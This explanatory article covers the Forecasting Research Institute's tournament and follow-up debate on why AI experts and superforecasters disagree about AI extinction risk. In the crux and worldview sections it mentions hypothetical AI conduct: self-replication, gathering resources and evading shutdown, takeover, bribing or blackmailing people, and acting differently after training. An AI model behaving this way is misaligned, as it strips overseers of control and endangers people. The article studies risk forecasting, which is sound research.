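# The Forecasting Research Institute's findings on why experts and superforecasters disagree about AI risk

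## The 2022 tournament and the gap it found

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which it asked two groups how likely artificial intelligence was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on world events. These were their final answers after four months of discussion, in which participants could win money for good arguments but mostly failed to persuade each other.

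Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, runs FRI with Josh Rosenberg and the psychologist Philip Tetlock. According to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger and Tetlock applied for a grant to run the tournament in the summer of 2021. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord had recently published his personal estimates of the main threats to humanity in *The Precipice*, and Covid had made one of those threats vivid. Many people cited Ord's estimates, but Karger and Tetlock could find no systematic survey of large numbers of specialists. Existing estimates of "AI risk" also used different definitions, ranging from people finding AI annoying to human extinction. FRI spent about six months writing definitions precise enough for people to disagree about the same thing.

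### Superforecasters and experts

The term superforecaster comes from the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran. The project won a forecasting competition organised by IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services. It recruited thousands of volunteers online and graded them with the Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes much more than hesitant ones because it squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the project named the top 2% of its volunteers superforecasters each year and put them on teams together the next. Typical questions asked who would win a foreign election or what the price of gold would be.

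Superforecasters have a measured record, but not on this kind of question. Most of the evidence on human forecasting concerns geopolitical events within two years, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues note in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, FRI's later study of the same dispute. Nobody has tested the accuracy of superforecasters' predictions over 80 years, and there is little evidence on how well they do in technical fields. The domain experts, whom FRI chose for their knowledge of a particular risk, mostly lack a comparable record. Karger thinks that which group to trust depends partly on how fast the world is changing. If only people at the frontier of AI can follow what is happening there, their knowledge should count for more than a good record from a period of slower change. Karger also warns against assuming that the truth lies somewhere between the two groups' forecasts, since both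 could be too high or both too low.

The tournament had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts, including 32 AI experts. Bridget Williams gives this split in an FRI post, but Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, reverses the two numbers in hers. FRI's full report also counts 80 experts, and Hadshar's own table shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, more than the 80 she says took part in the tournament.

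### How the tournament worked

The XPT ran from June through October 2022 in four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, before seeing anyone else's. FRI then put superforecasters on teams with other superforecasters, and experts on teams with experts from every field, and asked them to revise their forecasts. In the third stage, it combined these teams so that superforecasters and experts could argue with each other directly. In the last stage, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and updated its own if it found something new.

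All participants had to answer the questions about extinction and catastrophe. Each also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the largest AI training run would cost, and some people answered all 45. FRI asked participants to explain their forecasts in writing, and they wrote more than five million words. To encourage good arguments, FRI paid cash prizes to the participants whose comments and explanations were voted most useful by their teammates.

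Rewarding accuracy was harder. FRI could score a question about 2024 once the answer was known, but it could not pay participants prizes in 2100 or after human extinction. Shortly before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had written in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on accuracy comes slowly in this field and that good early proxies are hard to find. FRI therefore used reciprocal scoring for every date after 2030. Participants gave their own probability and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer. Those who predicted the others' answers best got the highest scores.

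A participant might believe the risk is 10% but expect the superforecasters to settle near 0.5% and the experts near 4%. The score depends only on how close the 0.5% and 4% are to those groups' actual forecasts, not on the participant's own 10%. Having to predict what careful people will conclude is meant to make participants think hard about the evidence. Hadshar cites some research in which people who were better at this task also made more accurate short-range forecasts, but it is unknown whether the link holds over decades.

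In the XPT, among both experts and superforecasters, people with higher reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. The five AI experts in the top fifth of scorers had a median of 0.24% for AI extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters as a whole. This is weak evidence for the skeptical side because it comes from only five people. The superforecasters' advantage in scoring also came entirely from predicting other superforecasters; the two groups did about equally well at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so they may simply know how the others think.

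### The numbers

FRI defined a catastrophe as an event in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. For extinction, it asked whether AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000". The medians below come from Hadshar and cover 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

| AI risk, median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
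| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The ratio between the two groups' forecasts is smaller for later dates. The AI experts' median forecast for extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters'. For 2050 it is about 37 times as high, and for 2100 about eight times. This would fit a disagreement that is partly about timing, although with numbers this small, slight changes in the forecasts can change the ratios a lot.

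The totals for all causes are separate from the AI figures and come from experts in every field. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median domain expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. At one point in the interview, Karger mistakenly quotes the 6% and 1% as the two groups' forecasts of extinction caused by AI.

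It is unclear how literally to take any of these percentages, because researchers know little about how to get good estimates of very unlikely events. FRI ran a parallel survey of the public, whose median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters and the AI experts. When FRI showed the same people a short list of rare events with their true probabilities and asked again, the median fell to one in 30 million. Some of that drop was probably anchoring, because when FRI removed the smallest numbers from the list, several respondents just picked the lowest one left. At the time of the interview, FRI had not tried this on the experts or the superforecasters, who presumably handle small probabilities better, though how much better is unknown. Comparing groups that answered the same question in the same format seems safer than relying on either group's absolute estimate.

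### AI against the other risks

Experts also gave higher probabilities than superforecasters for nuclear and biological extinction. Rosenberg and colleagues describe the difference as much more pronounced for AI, which is true in percentage points. The groups were 2.6 points apart on AI extinction by 2100. On nuclear extinction, the nuclear experts' median was 0.55% and the superforecasters' was 0.074%, less than half a point apart. But the ratios were similar, with the experts' figure about 7.4 times the superforecasters' for nuclear extinction and 7.9 times for AI extinction.

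The use of the forecasts determines whether their ratio or their difference in percentage points matters more. Karger points out that a cost-benefit analysis multiplies a probability by a cost, so its results will differ by the ratio of the forecasts. Someone trying to bring a risk under a fixed threshold, say 5%, should look at the difference in percentage points. AI stands out on that measure because the AI experts' forecast for catastrophe is 12%, far above such a threshold, while the superforecasters' is 2.13%, already below it.

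The biological comparison is weaker evidence because FRI asked about pathogens only once, in a survey after the main tournament, so those answers never went through the team stages. FRI had left pathogens out of the tournament because its funders worried that discussing them in detail could spread dangerous information. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.01% from an engineered pathogen and 0.0018% from a natural one, both far below their figure for AI.

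Superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, nearly twice their figure for an AI catastrophe, but they rated AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

Experts and superforecasters agreed almost exactly about natural causes such as asteroid impacts, with both putting the chance of extinction by 2100 at about 0.004%. Karger had half expected experts to be more pessimistic about everything, perhaps because they are worse calibrated at low probabilities, and this result counts against that explanation. Asteroids, unlike AI, have a long physical record from which anyone can estimate a base rate.

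The disagreement extended beyond AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, participants who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher estimates for biological and nuclear risks. If they had disagreed only about facts of machine learning, a person's view of AI would probably not predict their view of nuclear war.

### Four months of argument

In the first, private stage, the AI experts' median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 6%, and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, the medians had fallen to 3% and 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, and the experts' median went from twelve times the superforecasters' to about eight times. All of the narrowing came from the experts, since the superforecasters moved slightly away from them by lowering their own median.

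Karger puts little weight even on that change. It is statistically significant if the forecasts are treated as independent, but that assumption is doubtful because the forecasters had spent months on teams together. News during the tournament, including growing attention to AI safety, may also have caused part of the change. On most other questions, FRI either saw little convergence or lacked the early forecasts needed to measure it.

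Karger followed the exchanges as they happened, and some made no progress. An expert would cite Ord's book as grounds for a forecast, and a superforecaster would answer that it was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. In other threads, one person pointed out a fact the other had overlooked, and the other updated their view. The format may not have helped, since participants typed on an online platform and nobody guided them to the source of a disagreement. Some later complained that their teammates had barely engaged.

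Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, that the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants were Bayesian agents, people who revise their beliefs in proportion to the evidence. If two such people trust each other's honesty and competence, they should treat each other's differing views as evidence and revise their own.

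The groups agreed more about what to do. Hadshar reports that when FRI asked participants to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Nuclear risk came first only once, when superforecasters in the post-tournament survey divided an imaginary $50 billion on the assumption that nobody was yet spending anything.

### Agreement about the near future

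The experts' greater worry does not seem to come mainly from expecting faster progress. They expected only somewhat faster progress than the superforecasters, and both groups thought that very capable systems were coming this century. The experts' median date for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2030, against 2035 for the superforecasters. They expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, against 2050, and a broadly capable "advanced AI" by 2046, against 2060. When FRI compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, their median answers to the short-run questions were mostly close.

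This made the gap harder to explain, and harder to settle. Had the worried participants forecast a visibly different 2024 or 2030, the passing years would have shown who understood AI better, and the losing side would have had a reason to reconsider its view of 2100. With similar near-term forecasts, events could prove both groups right, or both wrong, and leave the larger question where it was. Karger compares the situation to standing at the start of a curve that may turn out flat or exponential: the early part looks much the same either way. When the first questions did resolve, the two groups turned out to have been almost equally accurate, as FRI reported in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

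The two groups disagreed about what capable AI would do to the world. AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would jump more than 15% above its previous high in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. FRI afterwards asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. Both groups' median forecasts for extinction by 2100 rose under this assumption, but the experts' remained higher, at 6% compared with 1% for the superforecasters.

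## The follow-up study: eight weeks of debate between the two sides

Several readers of the XPT results suspected that the forecasts had barely moved because the participants had debated too little. The blogger Scott Alexander thought many of them had never properly engaged with the arguments about AI extinction, and that even a smart person couldn't absorb those arguments in a couple of months of discussion that also covered a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed no participants with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also felt unprepared to argue that AI was underhyped, because he had mostly forgotten that some smart people thought the opposite. Damien Laird wrote that the teams seemed to post less as the tournament went on. If these critics were right, more time and better advocates should bring the forecasts closer together.

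FRI tried this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree must state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues describe it as partly a test of the critics' explanation, though Alexander and McCluskey published their posts that July, after the debate had ended. FRI also wanted to find cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's forecast of AI risk. These questions would usually be answered by 2030.

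### Who took part and what they did

FRI invited 11 skeptics from the XPT, nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% and had stood out for their careful written reasoning and cooperative manner. The concerned group consisted of 11 AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well, and FRI expected them to give forecasts above 10%. To find them, FRI started with names from the staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and then searched more widely, including at the research groups Rethink Priorities and Epoch. Open Philanthropy's staff recommended or approved the concerned experts.

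The foundation helped pick one of the teams, which partly answers the complaint about weak advocates, since it works on long-run risks and presumably knew who could argue the case. But the foundation is also a funder with a position in the debate. Because FRI selected both groups for their views, the gap between them can't be used to estimate how far experts and superforecasters disagree in general.

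Participants agreed to work three to ten hours a week for eight weeks at an hourly rate. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Before the debate, FRI asked the skeptics to read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, and other material that Open Philanthropy staff had suggested. Most skeptics also attended three question sessions with AI risk specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and ARIA, a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a one-on-one call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. FRI moderated about 35 of these calls. The rest of the debate took place on an online forum, where moderators stepped in a few times when it turned combative.

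The skeptics got the reading list and the seminars, and they spent more than twice as long on the project as the other side, so the study is a fairly good test of whether skeptics had simply missed the case for AI risk. It is a weaker test of whether AI experts had spent too little time with thoughtful people who disagreed with them, as some XPT readers also suspected.

### How far the forecasts moved

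The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that begins before 2100 and keeps either world output below a trillion dollars a year or the population below one million for at least a million years.

The skeptics' median forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. The two groups' forecasts did not overlap at the end, when the most worried skeptic was at 2% and the least worried member of the concerned group was at 2.4%. The skeptics showed no clear shift as a group, since their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46% while their median rose. Five of them raised their forecasts, four lowered theirs, one made no change and one corrected a typing error.

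In the concerned group, six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised one. Three of the six cited the way governments and the public had begun to respond to AI after the release of GPT-4 that spring. Their forecasts dropped by a combined 38 percentage points, out of 55 for the whole group, and one of them went from 60% to 30%. These three might well have made the same revisions without talking to a skeptic. A fourth had found evidence that *Homo sapiens* was less destructive to other human species than they had assumed, and a fifth gave no reason.

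The sixth participant did credit the discussions, but for a narrower change. They lowered their forecast from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but humans survive, which FRI's definition does not count as a catastrophe.

A few skeptics responded to the debate as well. One raised a forecast after discussing instrumental convergence, the idea that gathering resources and avoiding shutdown would help AI systems with very different goals. The same person later cut the forecast below its earlier level, partly because they expected regulation to stall the technology. Another doubled their forecast because most other people's were higher, partly reversing earlier cuts.

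### Whether each side understood the other

At the end, FRI asked all participants for the three best arguments on each side, then compared the arguments each group attributed to its opponents with those the opponents gave themselves. The lists mostly matched. Skeptics argued that extinction requires many separate things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical, and the concerned group listed all three. The skeptics knew that their opponents relied on fast progress, the difficulty of alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), and commercial incentives to be careless.

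The skeptics' summaries left out the argument that *survival* needs many separate things to go right, although Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one concerned participant who listed it in the survey. The skeptics also saw plain caution about unlikely disasters as one of the best arguments for worry, much more than the concerned group did.

FRI itself judged whether each side had understood the other's arguments, and did not ask participants about this during the project. Some volunteered that the other side had not understood them or had its facts wrong. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied; among the concerned, six were satisfied and three dissatisfied. People can also recite an argument accurately without having absorbed it, and absorbing it might take longer than eight weeks. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against the engagement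 explanation "moderate" in one place and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right for a survey of this kind with 22 people, though the study does make it hard to believe that explaining the problem to the skeptics would have been enough to make them agree.

Scholars in other fields often refine their views after an adversarial collaboration, but they rarely abandon their original theory. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave an answer too complicated to classify either way.

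### Measuring what would change a mind

The participants and FRI came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. FRI turned the most promising into 33 questions that took participants about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour each. For each question, participants gave the probability of a "yes" and the probability of existential catastrophe if the answer were "yes". FRI used those two numbers and the participant's current forecast of catastrophe to calculate the forecast if the answer were "no".

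It then scored the questions in two ways. The value of information (VOI) is how much a person expects the answer to change their own forecast. FRI measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another. For a new forecast $p$ and an old forecast $q$ it is

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = p\log_{10}\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_{10}\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

If $U$ is the catastrophe and $C$ is a "yes" on the crux, then

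$$\text{VOI} = P(C)\,D\big(P(U|C)\,\|\,P(U)\big) + P(\neg C)\,D\big(P(U|\neg C)\,\|\,P(U)\big)$$

Suppose Alice gives the catastrophe a 20% chance and a crux question a 35% chance of resolving "yes". A "yes" would move Alice's forecast of the catastrophe to 28%, and a "no" would move it to 15.7%. The divergences from the original forecast are about 0.0080 and 0.0027, and weighting them by 35% and 65% gives a value of information (VOI) of 0.0045. An oracle who told Alice whether the catastrophe would happen would have a VOI of 0.217, so the crux is worth about 2% of the oracle, similar to the concerned group's better questions. FRI found that each person's own best question was worth a median of 5.3% of the oracle in the concerned group and 9.5% among the skeptics.

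A question can be informative to one person and still do nothing for a disagreement. For that, FRI used the value of discrimination (VOD), which compares how far apart two people are now with how far apart they should expect to be once they know the answer. It measures the distance between forecasts $a$ and $b$ by adding the divergences in both directions:

$$J = D(a\,\|\,b) + D(b\,\|\,a)$$

$$\text{VOD} = J_{\text{now}} - \big[\bar{p}\,J_{\text{yes}} + (1-\bar{p})\,J_{\text{no}}\big]$$

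Here $\bar{p}$ is a compromise between the two people's probabilities of a "yes", which FRI calculates from the geometric mean of their odds. A positive VOD means that the answer should bring the pair closer together, and a negative one means that it should move them further apart.

### The best crux, worked through

The question that did most to narrow the disagreement was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests advanced AI models, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. Some version of this question was the best available crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. The runner-up was the best crux for only seven pairs.

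Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with the pair in the middle of the ranking, to whom they give the names Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, current forecast | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of a "yes" | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe if "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe if "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The compromise probability of a "yes" is 22.17%. The distance $J$ is 0.493 now, and its expected value after the answer is 0.466, a reduction of just over 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues give the reduction as 5.35% and say that the gap should shrink from 22.7 points to 21.48. That figure is 22.7 less 5.35%, but the percentage applies to $J$, not to the gap in points. Weighting the gaps after a "yes" and after a "no" by their probabilities gives about 21.7 points. On either figure, the best crux in the study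 is expected to remove about one point of a 23-point disagreement.

A "yes" would push Blake and Yael further apart, because Yael would become much more worried while Blake's view would hardly change. All of the expected narrowing comes from a "no", which is more likely and would lower Yael's forecast. Even this narrowing depends on using the compromise probability of a "yes", which is lower than Yael's 31.5% and so treats Yael as too pessimistic about the next few years. At Yael's own probability, Yael's two conditional forecasts average 22.9%, and the expected gap would stay at 22.7 points.

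The group medians show much the same pattern. After a "no", the median concerned participant would go from 25% to about 23%. After a "yes", the median skeptic would go from 0.1% to 1%, but the median skeptic gave a "yes" only a 1% chance, so that increase adds almost nothing to the expected change in the forecast. After a "yes", some of the concerned group would worry more because dangerous AI had arrived sooner, and others would worry less because the evaluators had caught it in time.

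### Why most questions did little

Six questions had no value for the median person in either group, including some that often come up in public arguments about AI. One was whether the US economy would grow by an average of 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. Many participants saw no clear link between growth and AI risk, and several pointed out that the US had grown that fast in the late 1990s. Another was whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before release. The median forecast was 80% among the concerned and 10% among the skeptics, but the answer would not have changed either group's median forecast of catastrophe, so this gap did not help explain their disagreement about 2100.

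Poor wording may have lowered the scores of other questions. Both groups considered instrumental convergence important, but a question about whether researchers would publish four peer-reviewed examples of it scored zero. One concerned participant thought such examples would be easy to produce, and one skeptic had already reviewed a paper that claimed to have one.

The two groups also wanted to know different things, although the top question for each was whether their own peers would change their minds. Beyond that, the skeptics cared about new lethal technologies and whether an AI would sway an election on its own initiative, while the concerned group cared more about alignment. Both groups gave a 5% chance that experts would agree by 2030 on a theoretical solution to alignment. Such agreement would lower the median concerned participant's risk estimate to 2% and leave the median skeptic's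 unchanged.

A very low forecast limits how much a person can expect to move. Their current probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone at 0.1% therefore cannot give more than a 10% chance to ending up at 1% or higher, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. During a call, one skeptic who had started at one in 100 million guessed that there was a 50% chance of changing the forecast in the next seven years, almost certainly upward. The skeptic then realized this meant the forecast was probably already too low, raised it tenfold, and later raised it again. Low forecasts also limit VOI. An oracle is worth about 70 times as much to a person at 25% as to a person at 0.1%, so FRI also reported each question's value as a share of the maximum.

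These scores are fragile. One question asked whether AI would cause two disasters of increasing size by 2030. When the concerned group answered in ten minutes, a "yes" would have raised their median forecast to 37%; when they spent an hour on it, a "yes" would have lowered it to 17%. Members of this group also tended to expect particular AI policies to change their forecasts little, but several cut their forecasts during the project because of policy news. FRI resampled its participants to see how much of the ranking was due to chance, and for most of the skeptics' questions it could not tell which were better. It also never asked how people would respond to several surprises at once, so a series of them might still close the gap even though single questions did not.

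FRI has also tried another way to find better questions. For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), interviewers asked 21 experts and three superforecasters to name plausible events that would substantially change their estimate of the risk of AI extinction, and to arrange them as a chain of warning signs over the century. The researchers wrote 75 forecasting questions from the answers, and eight superforecasters judged how informative they were. The questions with a 2030 deadline were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. The best new question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and governments failing to respond, was 6.3% as informative as knowing for certain whether AI will cause extinction, against 0.3% for the best popular one. The exact multiple means little, because there were only eight judges and some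 of their forecasts took a minute or less. The researchers also measured only how much an answer would change one person's estimate, so a question could score well even if its answer moved both sides equally and did not reduce their disagreement.

### What the definition left out

FRI's definition of existential catastrophe excludes a future in which AI systems take control of the world and people live on under them, though many would call that a catastrophe too. The participant who went from 65% to 55% put 10% on a takeover without extinction, so some of the group's apparent movement toward the skeptics came from reclassifying the danger. If the concerned group mostly fears losing control, and the skeptics mostly doubt that anything could kill everyone, a question about extinction may make them look further apart than they are.

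As a partial check, FRI asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned median was 32% and the skeptics' was 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues describe these forecasts as closer. The ratio between the medians is smaller, at 32 to one compared with 250 to one on the original question at the start of the project, but the gap in percentage points is wider, at 31 compared with 25. The skeptics evidently find mass death more likely than extinction, perhaps because people in remote places would be hard to reach, but the disagreement is not only about whether a few people would survive. Both questions require billions of deaths, so a takeover that killed few people would count as a "no" on both.

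## Timelines, worldviews, selection and bias as explanations of the gap

At one participant's suggestion, FRI also asked the 22 people in the debate study about a wider range of futures, some as far off as the year 3023. Their answers are the best evidence that the two groups disagree partly about when AI will become dangerous.

### Timelines

Rosenberg and colleagues defined "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Both groups expected it by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the skeptics and 88% in the concerned group. They disagreed about when, if ever, AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics. Three of the 11 skeptics said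 "never", and 2450 is only a rough figure because there were so few answers.

To find out why skeptics expected such a long delay, FRI read their written explanations and called three of them. Some thought that an AI able to do 95% of cognitive work would still leave a long tail of important tasks to humans, as has happened with self-driving cars. Others expected physical skills to lag behind mental ones, or useful training data to run out. The median skeptic also gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely used, compared with 4% in the concerned group. Concerned participants replied that an AI wouldn't need robots, because it could act through computers or bribe and blackmail people. They also expected human-level AI to speed up AI research and so shorten the remaining steps.

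FRI then asked about a set of bad outcomes from AI: human extinction, the loss of half the population, or life satisfaction falling below 4 out of 10 in the median country. The median country scored about 5.7 in 2020–2022.

| Median probability of any of these outcomes | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

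The skeptics' three periods add up to 39.6%, not 30%, because FRI took the median of each answer separately. Still, the concerned group clearly put nearly all of the danger in this century, while the skeptics put most of it later. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger concludes that both groups are worried about AI but disagree strongly about the timing. Rodriguez, who had assumed that skeptics expected society to handle AI well, found this alarming. If skeptics mostly expect trouble later, both groups have reason to want many of the same precautions.

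The agreement over 1,000 years is only partial, because the set includes outcomes far short of extinction, such as a government using AI to run a miserable surveillance state. For the period before 2100, FRI asked about each outcome separately. The medians for the outcomes that people would survive add up to about 8% in the concerned group and 7.5% among the skeptics. For the three kinds of extinction (by human misuse, by an AI's intention or by accident), they add up to 15.5% and 0.06%. Sums of medians are rough, but these suggest that the groups already agreed about how likely lesser disasters were this century, and that their disagreement was almost entirely about extinction.

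For the later periods, FRI asked only about the whole set of outcomes, so the skeptics' 30% may consist mostly of disasters that humanity would survive. Timing can explain the dispute about extinction only if the skeptics expect extinction later, and these answers don't show whether they do. One skeptic, whom FRI calls James, said that the risk would look substantially different over the next few centuries. But in the XPT, the experts' forecast was still six times as high as the superforecasters' when both assumed human-level AI by 2070.

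The concerned group also thought a very good outcome was more likely. They gave a 38% chance that in 2100 people will live with powerful AI and life satisfaction in the median country will be above 8 out of 10, while the skeptics gave this a 13.5% chance. The skeptics thought a middling outcome was more likely. So part of the disagreement is about how much AI will change the world, for better or worse.

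The two groups also disagreed about economic growth. The concerned group's median probability that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070 was 43%, and the skeptics' was 2%. Ten of the 22 participants said such growth would raise their forecast of catastrophe, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Stella, in the concerned group, would put the risk at 1% after such growth and at about 20% without it. FRI's question excluded output from AI systems outside human control, so Stella reasoned that a "yes" would show that people could control very capable AI. Vincent, also in the concerned group, would put the risk at 60% after such growth and 14% without it, reasoning that AI that useful would probably also be dangerous. People who agreed on the speed of AI progress could therefore still disagree widely about the risk.

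### Worldviews

Rosenberg and colleagues think that much of the remaining disagreement comes from broader beliefs about how the world works and what counts as good evidence. They base this on reading and moderating the debates, and did not test it. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would die out within a century, while the concerned group thought it was that humans would go on surviving alongside something smarter than themselves.

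The skeptics started from the view that most change is slow. They argued that people often underestimate how long it takes to adopt a new technology and how stubbornly they hold on to the old one. The concerned group replied that such base rates are a poor guide to a technology this transformative. They preferred to start from what happened to less intelligent species when humans arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents. Blake, a skeptic, answered that nobody has ever tried to hunt down every last cockroach, so a superior AI might ignore people. Several concerned participants thought an AI pursuing some other goal could wipe people out without aiming to, by taking the land, energy and materials they live on.

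Both groups also reasoned from long chains of events, but in opposite directions. A concerned participant called Teshi named the two styles "default-success" and "default-failure". If extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with a 25% chance once the earlier ones have happened, its probability is about 0.1%, the skeptics' median at the start of the project. If survival instead requires five things to go right, each with a 95% chance, its probability is 77%, which leaves a 23% chance of extinction, close to the concerned group's median. A consistent person would get the same answer both ways. In practice, people list the steps to one outcome and assign the remaining probability to the other, so their estimate depends heavily on which outcome they think needs explaining.

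The skeptics gave concrete examples of why killing everyone would be difficult. Iqaluit, the capital of the Canadian territory of Nunavut, has nearly 10,000 people and can be reached only by air or sea. About three quarters of Papua New Guinea's people live off the land in rural areas, and they alone would be more than seven million survivors. Pascal, in the concerned group, answered that an AI might first spend years running a booming economy, during which few people would remain out of reach and the AI would learn where they were. Others argued that a much smarter system would find methods that humans can't think of. The skeptics disliked this reply because it is hard to test.

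The skeptics had the same complaint about the theory that AI systems would develop dangerous goals. They said an AI could have countless goals, few of which require getting rid of humanity. The concerned group replied that, because of instrumental convergence, people would be an obstacle to almost any ambitious goal. Some skeptics expected AI trained on human writing to pick up human values. Stella replied that a system can imitate human behaviour throughout its training without thinking like a human, and then act differently in a new situation. Without a real demonstration of dangerous abilities, the skeptics gave such arguments little weight. They did not rule them out, since such a demonstration would have raised their median forecast tenfold.

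The skeptics also trusted society to respond. James compared humanity to an immune system and suggested that the more AI safety researchers worry, the more likely they are to fix the problem. Riley, in the concerned group, pointed to the spread of nuclear weapons and the weak response to climate change, and noted that regulation usually comes years after the first harm. A company that takes a risk with AI also keeps the profits while everyone shares the danger.

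In one call, Blake and Wesley, a concerned participant, struggled to get past these starting points. Blake said current safeguards did not look sufficient and better ones might not come in time, and admitted this might seem inconsistent with a very low forecast. Wesley could not see how anyone got from there to one in a thousand. The moderator suggested Blake was leaving room for countless possibilities nobody had thought of, and Blake thought that might be fair. Wesley then asked why humans should end up fine in 99% of those. By the end, Wesley thought most of their disagreement could not be resolved by forecasting questions.

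### Beliefs about causes, or moral values?

"Worldview" could also cover moral values, but some evidence suggests that these are not the main source of disagreement. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to analyse what guests on 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast* had said about AI. The models broke each opinion into its premises, including unstated ones, and sorted these by type. The study then paired optimists with pessimists, most of whom had never debated each other, and looked for the "root" disagreements, which do not depend on any other disagreement between the two.

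| Existential risk: type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| What is true now | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| What is desirable | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions make up the small remainder. Forecasts caused more than twice as much disagreement as expected from their share of the premises, while values caused less than expected. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure. FRI's participants argued over much the same points.

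Koçak and colleagues analyse only the reasoning people express, which may differ from the reasoning that led them to their opinion. They do not judge whether an argument is sound or why a speaker makes it, and they warn that two people in a real conversation might clear up some differences and discover others. Another weakness is that, across all topics, speakers left 42.5% of their value premises implicit, so the models had to infer them. Koçak and colleagues cite FRI's debate study as independent support for their conclusion that the dispute is not a moral one, but that support is thin because moral disagreement was not among the four explanations FRI set out to examine. Still, several of FRI's skeptics called a 1% risk of extinction unacceptably high, which makes it unlikely that they simply cared less about extinction.

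### Trust in one's own side

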